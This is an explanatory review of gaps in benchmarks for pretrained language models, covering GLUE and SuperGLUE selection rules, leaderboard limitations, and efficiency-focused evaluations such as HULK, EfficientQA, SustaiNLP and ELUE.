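# Gaps in the benchmarks for pretrained language models: compact models, robustness, specialist fields and languages

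## What a benchmark suite is, and the gaps named in 2021

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from large amounts of text. The training text needs no human labels because the words to be predicted are already in it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling in hidden words. OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. Developers then use the trained model for narrower tasks, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or answering questions about a passage.

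The two common ways to do that are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, from a few hundred to several hundred thousand, and changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). Prompting usually leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made prompting a test setting in its own right. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 was given 32 solved examples of each task and had to answer new questions with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot testing, or zero-shot when the model gets no examples. They also use "few-shot" for fine-tuning on a similarly small number of examples.

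To compare models, researchers must give them the same questions and mark the answers the same way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents one or more tasks or abilities. A research community typically uses it as "a shared framework for comparing AI models". Much of the argument about gaps depends on this last part of the definition, because anybody can publish a dataset and a metric, but they become a shared framework only if other people use them.

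A benchmark suite puts several datasets under one scoring rule. *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) set the usual pattern. It gathered nine existing English datasets, each with its own metric, such as the share of correct answers. A public leaderboard ranks models by their macro-average, the mean of the nine task scores. The test labels for four of the datasets are secret, so nobody can train on them. A developer runs the model on the test questions and uploads the predictions to a website, which marks them.

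Keeping test labels secret guards against cheating but seems to do little to keep a benchmark useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) analysed 60 benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. Private test sets had little effect on saturation, whereas a benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted it.

GLUE was soon outdated. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor with the same design and eight harder tasks. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) credits GLUE with unifying a field of scattered tests. Many later suites copied GLUE's form and even its name, including RussianSuperGLUE, IndicGLUE for Indian languages and CodeXGLUE for programming.

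### What the 2021 survey said was missing

In *AMMUS* (August 2021), Kalyan, Rajasekharan and Sangeetha surveyed pretrained language models built on the transformer, the network design behind both BERT and GPT. Their tables list 29 benchmark suites, but in section 8.7, a single paragraph, they wrote that there were "no benchmarks to evaluate" progress in compact models, the robustness of pretrained models, or models specific to social media and to other fields such as academic writing. The paragraph gives no criteria for what would count as a benchmark and describes no search.

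The neighbouring paragraphs partly explain the terms. Compact models mattered to Kalyan and colleagues because large models take up storage and respond slowly, and because most work on shrinking models had dealt with general English. They used "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to noise. Most models of the period split words into fragments before processing them, so one typing error could turn a familiar word into a string of unfamiliar pieces. Robustness usually has a broader meaning that also covers rewordings and text from unfamiliar sources.

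One of two requests in the same paragraph was for researchers to extend existing few-shot suites, such as FewGLUE, FLEX and FewCLUE, to more languages and fields.

Schick and Schütze (2020) created FewGLUE to compare a small fine-tuned model with GPT-3 in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. They could not reuse GPT-3's training examples, because for most tasks these changed with every test question. So they drew 32 examples at random from each SuperGLUE task, plus up to 20,000 more with the labels removed. Their method rewrites a task as a fill-in-the-blank question and then fine-tunes a model on it. A model with 223 million parameters (weights) averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets this way, and an improved version averaged 75.4. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 71.8, and a model trained on the full training sets reached 89.3. The small model's results rest on a single draw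 of 32 examples per task, and a different draw might have changed the scores.

Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) argued in *FLEX* that few-shot research had split into separate threads, each with its own tests, so nobody knew which techniques worked best or whether any beat a simple baseline. Their benchmark, built to address this, has 20 datasets and covers four situations: new categories from a familiar dataset, familiar categories in a new kind of text, wholly new tasks, and a pretrained model used with no intermediate training. It samples many small training sets with one to five examples per category, often with uneven numbers across categories, as is common in real data. It also includes zero-shot questions and provides no extra data for tuning, because earlier papers had differed on this, which made their scores hard to compare.

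*FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) appeared the same month, July 2021, for Chinese. It took six tasks from CLUE, the Chinese counterpart of GLUE, and added three. It supplied several training splits per task because results from so few examples vary a lot from one split to another. The paper's main finding was that the best few-shot method depended on the underlying model. One method performed best with RoBERTa and a different one with ERNIE, both BERT-style pretrained models.

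The survey's other request was for diagnostic leaderboards, such as ExplainaBoard. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ExplainaBoard*, made three criticisms of ordinary leaderboards: a single number hides a system's strengths and weaknesses, a static table does not allow further analysis, and most rankings do not show how reliable they are. ExplainaBoard groups test questions by some attribute, scores each group separately and gives each score a confidence interval. In one case study, on finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, LUKE had the best overall score but did worse than the runner-up on people's names, and it was less accurate on longer names.

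At its release, ExplainaBoard covered 12 tasks and about 400 systems. This kind of analysis needs every answer a system gave, which researchers did not normally publish, so Liu and colleagues had to implement 265 of the systems themselves. Extending such leaderboards to other fields, as the survey called for, would therefore have required new software and a change in what researchers release.

### Checking the claim

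For social media, Section 8.7's claim that no such benchmark exists contradicts the survey itself. The survey's table of benchmarks lists two for social media, TweetEval for English and UMSAB for eight languages, both with public leaderboards. An earlier section recommends both for this purpose, and Section 8.7 cites them a few lines before the claim. Perhaps the intended point was that two suites made up entirely of tweet classification were not enough. That would be a reasonable complaint, but the survey does not make it.

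Academic text also had tests. *SPECTER* (2020) introduced SciDocs, seven tasks on scientific papers that test how well a model represents whole documents. Two of the nine tasks in FewCLUE, which section 8.7 mentions by name, use abstracts from Chinese academic papers. One task is to sort abstracts from 13 disciplines into 67 finer categories, such as oral medicine and mechanical engineering, and the other is to judge whether a list of keywords belongs to a paper.

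For compact models, the counterexamples go back at least to February 2020. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *HULK*, measured how much time and money pretrained models need to reach a set score on three tasks, and put the results on a leaderboard. Their results show that parameter count can be a poor guide to training time. ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, took 341 seconds of fine-tuning to reach the target on the name-finding task, while BERT-large, with 334 million, took 90. There were also contests, including EfficientQA and the one described in Wang and Wolf (2020), *Overview of the SustaiNLP 2020 Shared Task*, which measured the energy a model used on SuperGLUE.

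Existing resources for testing robustness included CheckList, the adversarial dataset ANLI, and the toolkits TextFlint and Robustness Gym. Two months before the survey, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) had also put computational efficiency and robustness on the same leaderboard. Developers submit the model itself, and the platform runs it on fixed hardware and records accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To measure robustness, it adds typing errors and small paraphrases to the questions and checks whether the model's predictions change.

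So the claim of "no benchmarks" is false if taken literally. It is also false by the survey's own standard, which says a benchmark usually consists of a set of datasets, a leaderboard and a single metric. TweetEval meets that description, and HULK more or less does.

Still, the survey's claim had a real basis. Ma and colleagues, who had every reason to know the alternatives, wrote that memory, speed and robustness had "traditionally been absent from leaderboards", and that contests which made entrants report or limit their resource use were "few and far between". The survey's table of social media models also suggests that the field had no agreed benchmark. It lists eight models and names TweetEval or UMSAB as the test for only one, XLM-R-Twitter, which comes from the same paper as UMSAB. This count is rough, because some of the other entries list only "tweet classification", which could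 include TweetEval.

Few-shot testing was in a similar position. In November 2021, when FewGLUE, FLEX and FewCLUE were all available, Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced another few-shot suite, *CLUES*, arguing that the field lacked "standardized evaluation benchmarks" and that different papers used different settings. A benchmark is standard when most developers of the relevant kind of model report results on it, so that readers can compare them. "Standardized" is a better word for the survey's claim too, because the claim that compact models, robustness and specialist fields had no standard benchmark is quite defensible for August 2021.

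### Three kinds of gap

The word "gap" has been covering several different problems, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of gap is a *missing test*, which can be filled by collecting data and writing the test. According to Xu and colleagues, few-shot learning in Chinese had no test until FewCLUE.

A *missing standard* is a gap where tests exist, but too few developers report any one of them for results to be comparable. The problem is common and current. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks and reports that many never came into wide use. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports an audit of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, of which 35% gave no result on any multilingual dataset.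 Developers almost never used tests written directly in the languages concerned, such as AfroBench, IrokoBench and MILU. Adding another test does little to fix this and may spread results across even more tests.

An *invalid standard* is a benchmark that most developers report but that does not measure what it is said to measure. It lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity. Only about half of the articles discussed the validity of their benchmark, and nearly every one had at least one weakness. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that any benchmark is specific and finite, so no collection of datasets can represent "language understanding" in general.

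GLUE gives some idea of how large the discrepancy can be. Alongside its nine ranked tasks, it has a diagnostic set of about 1,100 handmade examples of features such as negation and quantifiers, scored so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In mid-2019, when the best systems had passed the human estimate on the main score (88.4 against 87.1), performance on the diagnostic set was 0.42, against 0.80 for people. GLUE's designers chose these examples to be instructive and warned against using them to measure overall performance, so the two diagnostic scores do not show how far the main score overstated the models' understanding. But they make it hard to treat the models' lead on the main score as evidence that the models understood English better than people did.

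## How the rules of GLUE and SuperGLUE decide what they leave out

Six researchers built GLUE, and a year later they built SuperGLUE with two others. They wrote down their rules for both suites and gave reasons for most of them, so each omission can be traced to a decision. Some omissions were deliberate, while others were side effects of making the suites easy to use.

### GLUE: existing data and short inputs

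Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets because researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. Two of the nine tasks use single sentences, one testing whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical and the other whether it can judge if a line from a film review is favourable. Three test how close two sentences are in meaning. The other four are forms of textual entailment, which means judging whether one piece of text follows from another.

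Reusing data saves work and avoids the risks of an untried dataset, but it limits a suite to what people have already labelled. GLUE's English text comes mostly from news, Wikipedia, film reviews, fiction and the question site Quora. A suite built this way could not include a language or field that had no well-known public dataset.

GLUE also requires only that a model take in one or two sentences and return a label or a similarity score. Almost any system can meet this requirement, but it excludes tasks that involve long documents, generating text or search.

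The lack of search tasks matters because BERT-style models, usually called encoders, are widely used to find relevant documents as well as to classify text. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of two encoders in which the one with the higher GLUE score was much worse at search. DeBERTaV3-base averaged 88.1 on GLUE and BERT-base 84.7, but after identical fine-tuning for search, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and BERT-base scored 38.9.

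Robustness gets slightly more attention. MNLI, the largest entailment task, has a "matched" test set from the same kinds of source as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other kinds. The mismatched set tests models on out-of-distribution data (data from a source the model was not fine-tuned on), but it contributes only one eighteenth of the total score, because GLUE averages the two MNLI scores and then averages the nine tasks. It was also no harder for the best baseline model in the GLUE paper, which scored 74.5 on the mismatched set and 74.1 on the matched one. The grammar task, CoLA, also has test sentences from familiar and unfamiliar sources, but GLUE reports a single figure for both, which would hide any drop.

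### SuperGLUE's six criteria

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals, which they judged by six criteria.

| Criterion | What a task needed | What this tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | To test understanding of, and reasoning about, English texts | All other languages |
| Difficulty | To be too hard for the best systems of 2019 but solvable by most college-educated English speakers | Specialist fields, and anything models already did well |
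| Evaluability | An automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement | Some tasks that involve writing text |
| Public data | Existing public training data, preferably with a private test set | Fields and languages in which nobody had published data |
| Format | Preferably, simple inputs and outputs | Tasks that need a purpose-built model |
| Licence | Permission to use and redistribute the data for research | Much medical text |

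SuperGLUE's difficulty criterion excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as understanding "medical notes or scientific papers". Wang and colleagues also turned down many medical datasets because the owners usually give access only to people with permission and credentials. Excluding specialist tasks is reasonable for a test of general English, since a model might fail on a medical note only because it does not know the drug names. But it makes a SuperGLUE score very weak evidence of how well a model would do in a hospital.

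Neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE has a scored task made of social media posts, but no rule excluded them. Their absence seems to result from which datasets existed and which ones people proposed. GLUE's unscored diagnostic set does include sentences based on Reddit posts and academic papers.

The English-only rule was easier to fix than the others because researchers elsewhere could copy the design, as they did for Chinese, Russian and other languages.

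### The human and BERT filters

The team then tested each proposal that met the criteria by fine-tuning BERT on it and, for most tasks, hiring crowd workers to estimate how well people do. The workers first practised on up to 30 examples with the answers available. Those who did well enough then answered test questions, which for most tasks were a random sample of 100. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The team kept a task if people did well on it and BERT did clearly worse.

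This procedure is another obstacle for specialist fields. Crowd workers cannot learn radiology from thirty practice examples, so they would have scored poorly on a radiology task and the task would have been rejected.

The paper's appendix lists some of the rejected tasks. QuAC (questions asked over a conversation) and STREUSLE (labelling the meanings of words and phrases) had formats so unlike the rest that the team worried entrants would spend their effort on special designs for them. Other tasks were too hard to teach to crowd workers. In spotting insincere questions from Quora, BERT scored 67.2 and the workers 66.7. In rating the empathy and distress in people's reactions to news stories, BERT matched the workers on empathy and beat them on distress.

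The remaining rejected tasks were too easy for BERT. It scored 82.3% at judging whether a search query is well formed, against an estimated 88.4% for people, and the team considered that difference too small. The team also rejected GAP, a test of ambiguous pronouns balanced between men and women, because BERT scored 91.0 and people 94.9.

Of the tasks that SuperGLUE left out, PAWS is the most relevant to robustness. It consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning because some words have been swapped. It was built to catch models that treat shared words as proof of shared meaning. SuperGLUE excluded it because BERT scored 91.9%, above the crowd workers' 84%. But BERT had first trained on PAWS's own examples, as the public-data criterion more or less guarantees. Its score therefore shows that BERT can learn to handle such pairs after seeing thousands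 of them, but not how a model trained on ordinary paraphrases would do, which is what a robustness test needs to measure. Later researchers had to build such tests separately, including AdvGLUE, which contains deliberately misleading versions of GLUE questions.

### What the average hides

Eight tasks remained after selection. The table gives the SuperGLUE paper's test scores for BERT, people, and a baseline that always gives the most common answer. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two metrics, which SuperGLUE averages to get the task score.

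| Task | What the model must do | Most common answer | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 62.3 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 35.05 | 79.65 | 97.35 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 50.0 | 70.6 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 30.7 | 47.0 | 66.85 |
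| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news story | 32.95 | 71.65 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 50.3 | 71.6 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | | **47.1** | **69.0** | **89.8** |

BERT's eight scores total 551.7, for an average of 68.96, published as 69.0. On WSC, BERT did slightly worse than a program that always gives the most common answer, but the test has only 146 questions, so the difference is about one question. BERT seems to have learned nothing useful about the task, probably because it had only 554 training examples, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The average doesn't show this. Replacing all of BERT's WSC answers with the most common answer would have raised its average to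 69.1.

On MultiRC, BERT got 70.0 on the metric that treats each candidate answer separately, but it marked all the answers correctly for only 24.0% of the questions. The task score of 47.0 is the average of these two results and doesn't describe either of them well.

Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair basis for any other weighting. That is defensible, but it means a question in a small task counts for much more than one in a large task. One WSC question contributes about 0.09 points to the overall score, nearly 70 times as much as one of the roughly 10,000 questions in ReCoRD.

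### What the score ignores

The score does not reflect a model's size or speed. Any system that can produce answers may enter SuperGLUE, and entrants may use different models for its eight tasks. They upload only their answers, so the website has no model to measure. Entrants can submit at most twice a day and six times a month, which protects the hidden labels from repeated guessing, though the paper introducing ELUE, a later benchmark for efficient models, criticizes such limits.

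The top of the leaderboard showed this effect in January 2021. A single DeBERTa model from Microsoft, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9. Microsoft's ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, scored 90.3 and took first place. An ensemble takes more computing because several models must process every question, but the ranking was based only on scores. In the same announcement, Microsoft said that DeBERTa was much more energy-efficient than Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters. That may be more useful to know for somebody who pays for the computing, but it did not affect the ranking.

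SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets do not count toward its overall score either. One is GLUE's diagnostic set with simpler labels. The other, Winogender, is close to a robustness test. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and it measures how often the model gives both the same answer. A high score can be misleading. BERT gave the same answer for 97.8% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 51.7%, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect 100. They add that a bad result is clear evidence of gender bias, but a good one does not rule it out.

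Entrants must submit answers for the diagnostic sets, but wrong answers don't lower their ranking. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard. VEGA v2 ranks first despite scoring −0.4 on the broad diagnostic set, where guessing would score 0 and the next four systems score between 67.8 and 72.9. On Winogender, it scores a perfect 100. A crude baseline that ignores word order got exactly the same two scores in the original SuperGLUE paper. The best system on the scored tasks is unlikely to have understood so little, so the team probably submitted placeholder answers.

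### How both suites filled up

The best baseline in the GLUE paper scored 70.0. OpenAI's first GPT model then reached 72.8 and BERT 80.2. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the leading system had passed the human estimate.

SuperGLUE initially left models more room for improvement. The best baseline, BERT with extra training on related tasks, scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close, but by early January 2021 DeBERTa and a Google system called T5 + Meena had become the first two to pass the human baseline, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. On WSC, where BERT had done no better than always giving the same answer, the leading system in the table that Tedeschi and colleagues reproduce scored 98.6.

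SuperGLUE's selection criteria made some of this likely. SuperGLUE kept tasks because BERT did badly on them, so it measured the gap between people and one generation of models. The criteria did not ensure that the tasks would be hard for the next generation.

"Passing the human baseline" may also not have meant much. The single DeBERTa model scored 0.1 points higher than people, roughly the value of one WSC question. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that on almost all the tasks, people and models answered different sets of questions. The human estimate for BoolQ comes from 100 questions, 3% of the test set. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team handled itself, which could have affected how hard people tried. Some of the official answers are also wrong or debatable. For example, one passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable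 substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

Tedeschi and colleagues count six tasks out of ten on which the best system beats people. One of the six is Winogender, where the best score is a suspicious 100 from VEGA v2. On the eight scored tasks, the best system beats people on five, and people are still ahead on COPA, WiC and WSC. These objections weaken the claim that models had become better than people at understanding English, but SuperGLUE was still a poor way to compare the strongest models, because the top five systems were by then mostly within a few points of each other on each task.

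### Who still reports them

GLUE is still a standard benchmark for comparing small encoders, whose scores have more room to differ. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares 17 encoders with 110 million to 434 million parameters, including its own two, and all of them have GLUE scores, ranging from 84.0 to 91.0. For still smaller models, Shtopko and colleagues report GLUE averages between 79.0 and 86.0 for four English encoders of up to 35 million parameters. They copied the older models' scores from earlier papers, which was possible only because earlier developers had also reported GLUE.

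However, these developers use a somewhat different GLUE from the 2018 original. Both papers use the development sets, whose labels are public, instead of the hidden test sets. Both also leave out WNLI, the GLUE version of the WSC task. None of the original baseline models could beat always choosing the most common answer on WNLI, so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them. Park and colleagues also report only the matched half of MNLI, so their average no longer includes GLUE's small test of unfamiliar text. On the sentence-similarity task, one paper reports Pearson correlation and the other Spearman, while the original GLUE used the mean of the two.

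Using public labels can also inflate scores. Shtopko and colleagues fine-tune each model with many combinations of settings and report the best development score, which tends to be too high because the same questions are used to choose the settings and to score the model. Using a single random seed adds noise. Their 31-million-parameter model beats a rival of nearly the same size, Ettin-Enc-32m, by 86.0 to 83.5, and about four fifths of that lead comes from two tasks, CoLA and RTE. RTE's development set has fewer than 300 questions, so an eight-point lead there is about 22 questions. The comparison is fair in that the rival's scores come from the same procedure, but small differences between GLUE averages, such as UltraBERT's 0.2-point lead over the next-best encoder, are not very reliable.

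The BabyLM challenge is the other regular user. Its entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in the stricter track, to study how a system could learn language from about as much text as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which combines fine-tuning with tests that need no further training. Fine-tuning suits these models because, as the organisers note, models this small have difficulty learning from examples in a prompt. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the seven fine-tuning tasks, four from SuperGLUE (BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE and WSC) and three from GLUE (MRPC, QQP and MNLI). A separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), fine-tunes models on tasks in the style of CLUE, GLUE's Chinese counterpart.

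Researchers interested in small models are now the main users of GLUE and SuperGLUE, although neither suite has ever scored efficiency. They account for it informally, by grouping models by size or by limiting the training data before accepting entries.

### Can any set of tasks stand for language understanding?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 position paper by Raji and four co-authors, raises an objection that better selection rules would not answer. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms have labels such as "The Carrot Room", and a last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark can no more cover "general language understanding" than a museum can contain everything in the world.

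They also argue that if GLUE really measured a general ability, a theory of that ability should have determined the tasks. Instead, they see "samples of convenience", chosen from what people in the field proposed and then filtered by practical matters such as licences and formats. (They attribute the 30 proposals to GLUE, although SuperGLUE issued the call.) They find no systematic coverage of negation or of pragmatics, which is how context affects what a speaker means. They object to mixing knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. A person can use the same knowledge of English grammar on any topic, but there is no limit to the facts a reader might need to understand a text.

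GLUE's diagnostic set has separate categories for negation, double negation and words such as "unhappy", but it does not count towards the score, so the complaint about negation holds only for the score. The main criticism, that convenience shaped the selection of tasks, fits SuperGLUE's own account. Four of its six criteria concern whether a task is practical to run and mark, and the other two concern what it tests.

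Wang and colleagues wanted a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" that any method could attempt. They compared GLUE with decaNLP, which recast ten tasks, including summarisation and writing database queries, as question answering. They thought decaNLP's goal was more ambitious but "less immediately practical". Because GLUE used simple formats and familiar datasets, a researcher with a new method could get a comparable score quickly. GPT and BERT, which the designers had not anticipated when they chose the tasks, both became well known partly through their GLUE results. A suite built on a theory of language might have been more valid, but it would have needed new data and agreement on the theory, and fewer people might have used it.

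Raji and colleagues disagree with GLUE's designers less than they seem to. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model's ability carries over from one included task to another, which is much of what its designers wanted. They object to broader claims based on the score, such as Microsoft's statement that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result was "an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft's next sentence said that the model was nowhere near human-level understanding, but the objection still holds, because a 0.1-point lead on eight English tasks is poor evidence of progress towards general AI.

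The argument that no finite test can be general applies to every test, so it doesn't help identify which omissions matter most. It does count against adding tasks to GLUE until nothing is missing, an obvious remedy that Raji and colleagues explicitly reject. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, along with other methods such as adversarial tests, error analysis, and measurements of a model's energy use and memory.

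## Scoring small models on cost as well as quality

Developers make compact models so that they can run on a phone, answer faster or use less energy. An accuracy ranking doesn't measure these benefits, so it tends to put a compact model below the large model it replaces. In *Towards Efficient NLP*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-style models of many sizes on the same six datasets. The table gives some of their results.

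| Model | Parameters (millions) | Arithmetic operations (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 46.0 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 13.1 | 90.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 13.9 | 89.9 |
| ElasticBERT, first 6 layers | 67 | 6.7 | 89.4 |
| BERT-base | 109 | 13.4 | 88.2 |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 67 | 6.7 | 87.6 |
| DistilBERT | 67 | 6.7 | 86.9 |

RoBERTa-large has the best score, but six layers of ElasticBERT come within 2.9 points of it with about a seventh of the arithmetic. Which is better depends on how much computation the user has available. RoBERTa-large is on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on quality without using more computation, or on computation without losing quality. DistilBERT is off the frontier, and a poor choice however much computation is available, because TinyBERT has as many parameters, does as much arithmetic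 and scores higher.

Which models are on the frontier depends on whether they are compared by parameter count or by the amount of arithmetic they do. By parameter count, ALBERT-base is on the frontier and six-layer ElasticBERT is not, because ALBERT-base scores higher at less than a fifth of the size. When the measure is arithmetic, ElasticBERT is on the frontier, since it does half as much as ALBERT-base. ALBERT-base is then off the frontier because RoBERTa-base scores higher with less arithmetic.

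### What each measure of cost misses

Parameters are easy to count, and their number largely determines how much storage a model needs. It is a worse guide to speed, as HULK's fine-tuning times for ALBERT showed. ALBERT has few parameters because all its layers share one set of weights. But *A Survey on Model Compression and Acceleration for Pretrained Language Models* (Xu and McAuley, 2023) points out that the model still has to run every layer. It therefore does slightly more arithmetic than a BERT model with the same number of layers.

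Parameter counts also leave out how precisely a model stores its numbers. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) timed models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Granite4 1B, with 16-bit numbers, produced 0.89 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while the larger Granite4 3B, with numbers of about 4 bits, produced 1.4.

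The number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a model needs does not depend on the machine. However, a processor can do some operations at the same time and others only one after another, so two models with equal FLOPs can run at different speeds. Liu and colleagues found that three software libraries for counting FLOPs could give different totals for this type of model, and that all three missed some operations.

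Users notice running time, but it depends on the hardware and software as well as the model. Islam, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model*, found that Llama 3.2 1B took 4.06 seconds to answer an exam question on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 0.57 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor (GPU). Tokens per second can also leave out a delay, because a model has to process the prompt before it produces anything. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *LM-METER*, found that this step took 9.3 seconds for Gemma-2-2B on a Pixel 8 Pro phone.

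Memory readings can depend on how a test is run as well as on the model. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) recorded 2,201 MiB for Pythia-1.4B, although its weights alone should take about 5,400 MiB at the 32-bit precision they used. They had loaded several models in one long-running program, and they warn that the readings partly reflect what the program had done earlier.

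Energy matters for batteries and electricity bills, but it is hard to measure accurately. A hardware meter records the power a device draws, and *Towards Accurate and Reliable Energy Measurement of NLP Models* (2020) used one to test four models on two desktop computers. Many other studies rely on software estimates. Lamouille and colleagues, for example, estimated the current from how busy the processor was, and put the uncertainty at 15–20%.

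### Two contests from 2020

A benchmark can fix either resource use or quality and rank models on the other, which avoids combining the two into one score. EfficientQA, a contest that Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) describe in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, used size as the measure of resource use. Systems had to answer questions that people had typed into Google, using only knowledge stored in the system. Three tracks ranked systems on accuracy, one with no size limit, one with a limit of 6 GiB and one with a limit of 500 MiB. In the fourth, the winner was the smallest system that reached 25% accuracy.

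Size meant the whole package on disk, including the code, the model's weights and any text the system searched, so knowledge moved from the weights into a database still counted. Many of the best entries discarded parts of Wikipedia. One entry in the 6 GiB track used a classifier to cut 21 million passages to 1.6 million. Another compressed its files with an archiving program, which reduces the system's size on disk but not necessarily the memory it needs to run.

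In the track that limited systems to 500 MiB, the winner depended on how the answers were marked. A team from University College London and Facebook won under automatic marking, which compared each answer with a short list of reference answers and often rejected correct ones. Its system stored ready-made pairs of questions and answers, and returned the answer to the most similar question. When people marked the answers, an entry from the Korean company NAVER won instead. *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) explains the NAVER team's methods and reports making a reference system 160 times smaller, with an accuracy drop of 4% on the contest's test set.

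SustaiNLP 2020 ranked systems by the energy they used on seven of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, leaving out WSC because its dataset is so small. Wang and Wolf ran each entry three times on the same type of machine. They counted the energy used to answer the test questions but not the energy used in training, because developers train a model a few times but use it many more times.

All six entries came from one team, which combined distillation, pruning and lower-precision numbers with faster software. The entry that used the least energy needed 15.2 watt-hours on a GPU, compared with 328.8 for BERT-base. Its average score was 63.8, slightly below BERT-base's 64.5.

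The entry cut energy use 22-fold and lost only 0.7 points on average, but that loss was small because the entry gained 7.2 points on COPA, where BERT-base got 50.8% and guessing would get 50%. On the other six tasks, it lost an average of 2.1 points. The energy total also depends heavily on one task, ReCoRD, which accounted for 88% of BERT-base's energy use but only a seventh of its score. An entrant could therefore do well mainly by using less energy on ReCoRD.

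The energy readings were noisy too. Two entries ran the same model on ReCoRD without a GPU, but one used 58.8 watt-hours and the other 82.8. Wang and Wolf attribute such variation to differences in the running environment. The 22-fold saving is far too large to be noise, but a ranking of entries with similar readings might not be reliable.

### ELUE: a model's lead at equal computation

Liu and colleagues built ELUE (Efficient Language Understanding Evaluation) to compare models across a range of computing requirements. It has six English datasets. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews to classify as favourable or unfavourable. SNLI and SciTail, which draws on science exams, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. MRPC and STS-B test how well a model can judge whether two sentences are close in meaning. The designers chose common datasets and did not prioritise difficulty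 because they mainly wanted to compare efficiency.

Developers upload their model's answers and a code file that defines the model, from which ELUE calculates the model's parameter count and FLOPs. This is cheaper than running every model on the organisers' machines, as Dynaboard does, but ELUE cannot measure speed or energy use this way.

ELUE has four size tracks, for models below 40, 55, 70 and 110 million parameters, and ranks the models in each by average score. But parameter count doesn't measure how much arithmetic a model does. ALBERT-large has only 18 million parameters, so it qualifies for the smallest track, where its average of 90.5 would be hard to beat. Yet it does more than seven times as much arithmetic as six-layer ElasticBERT, which is too big for that track.

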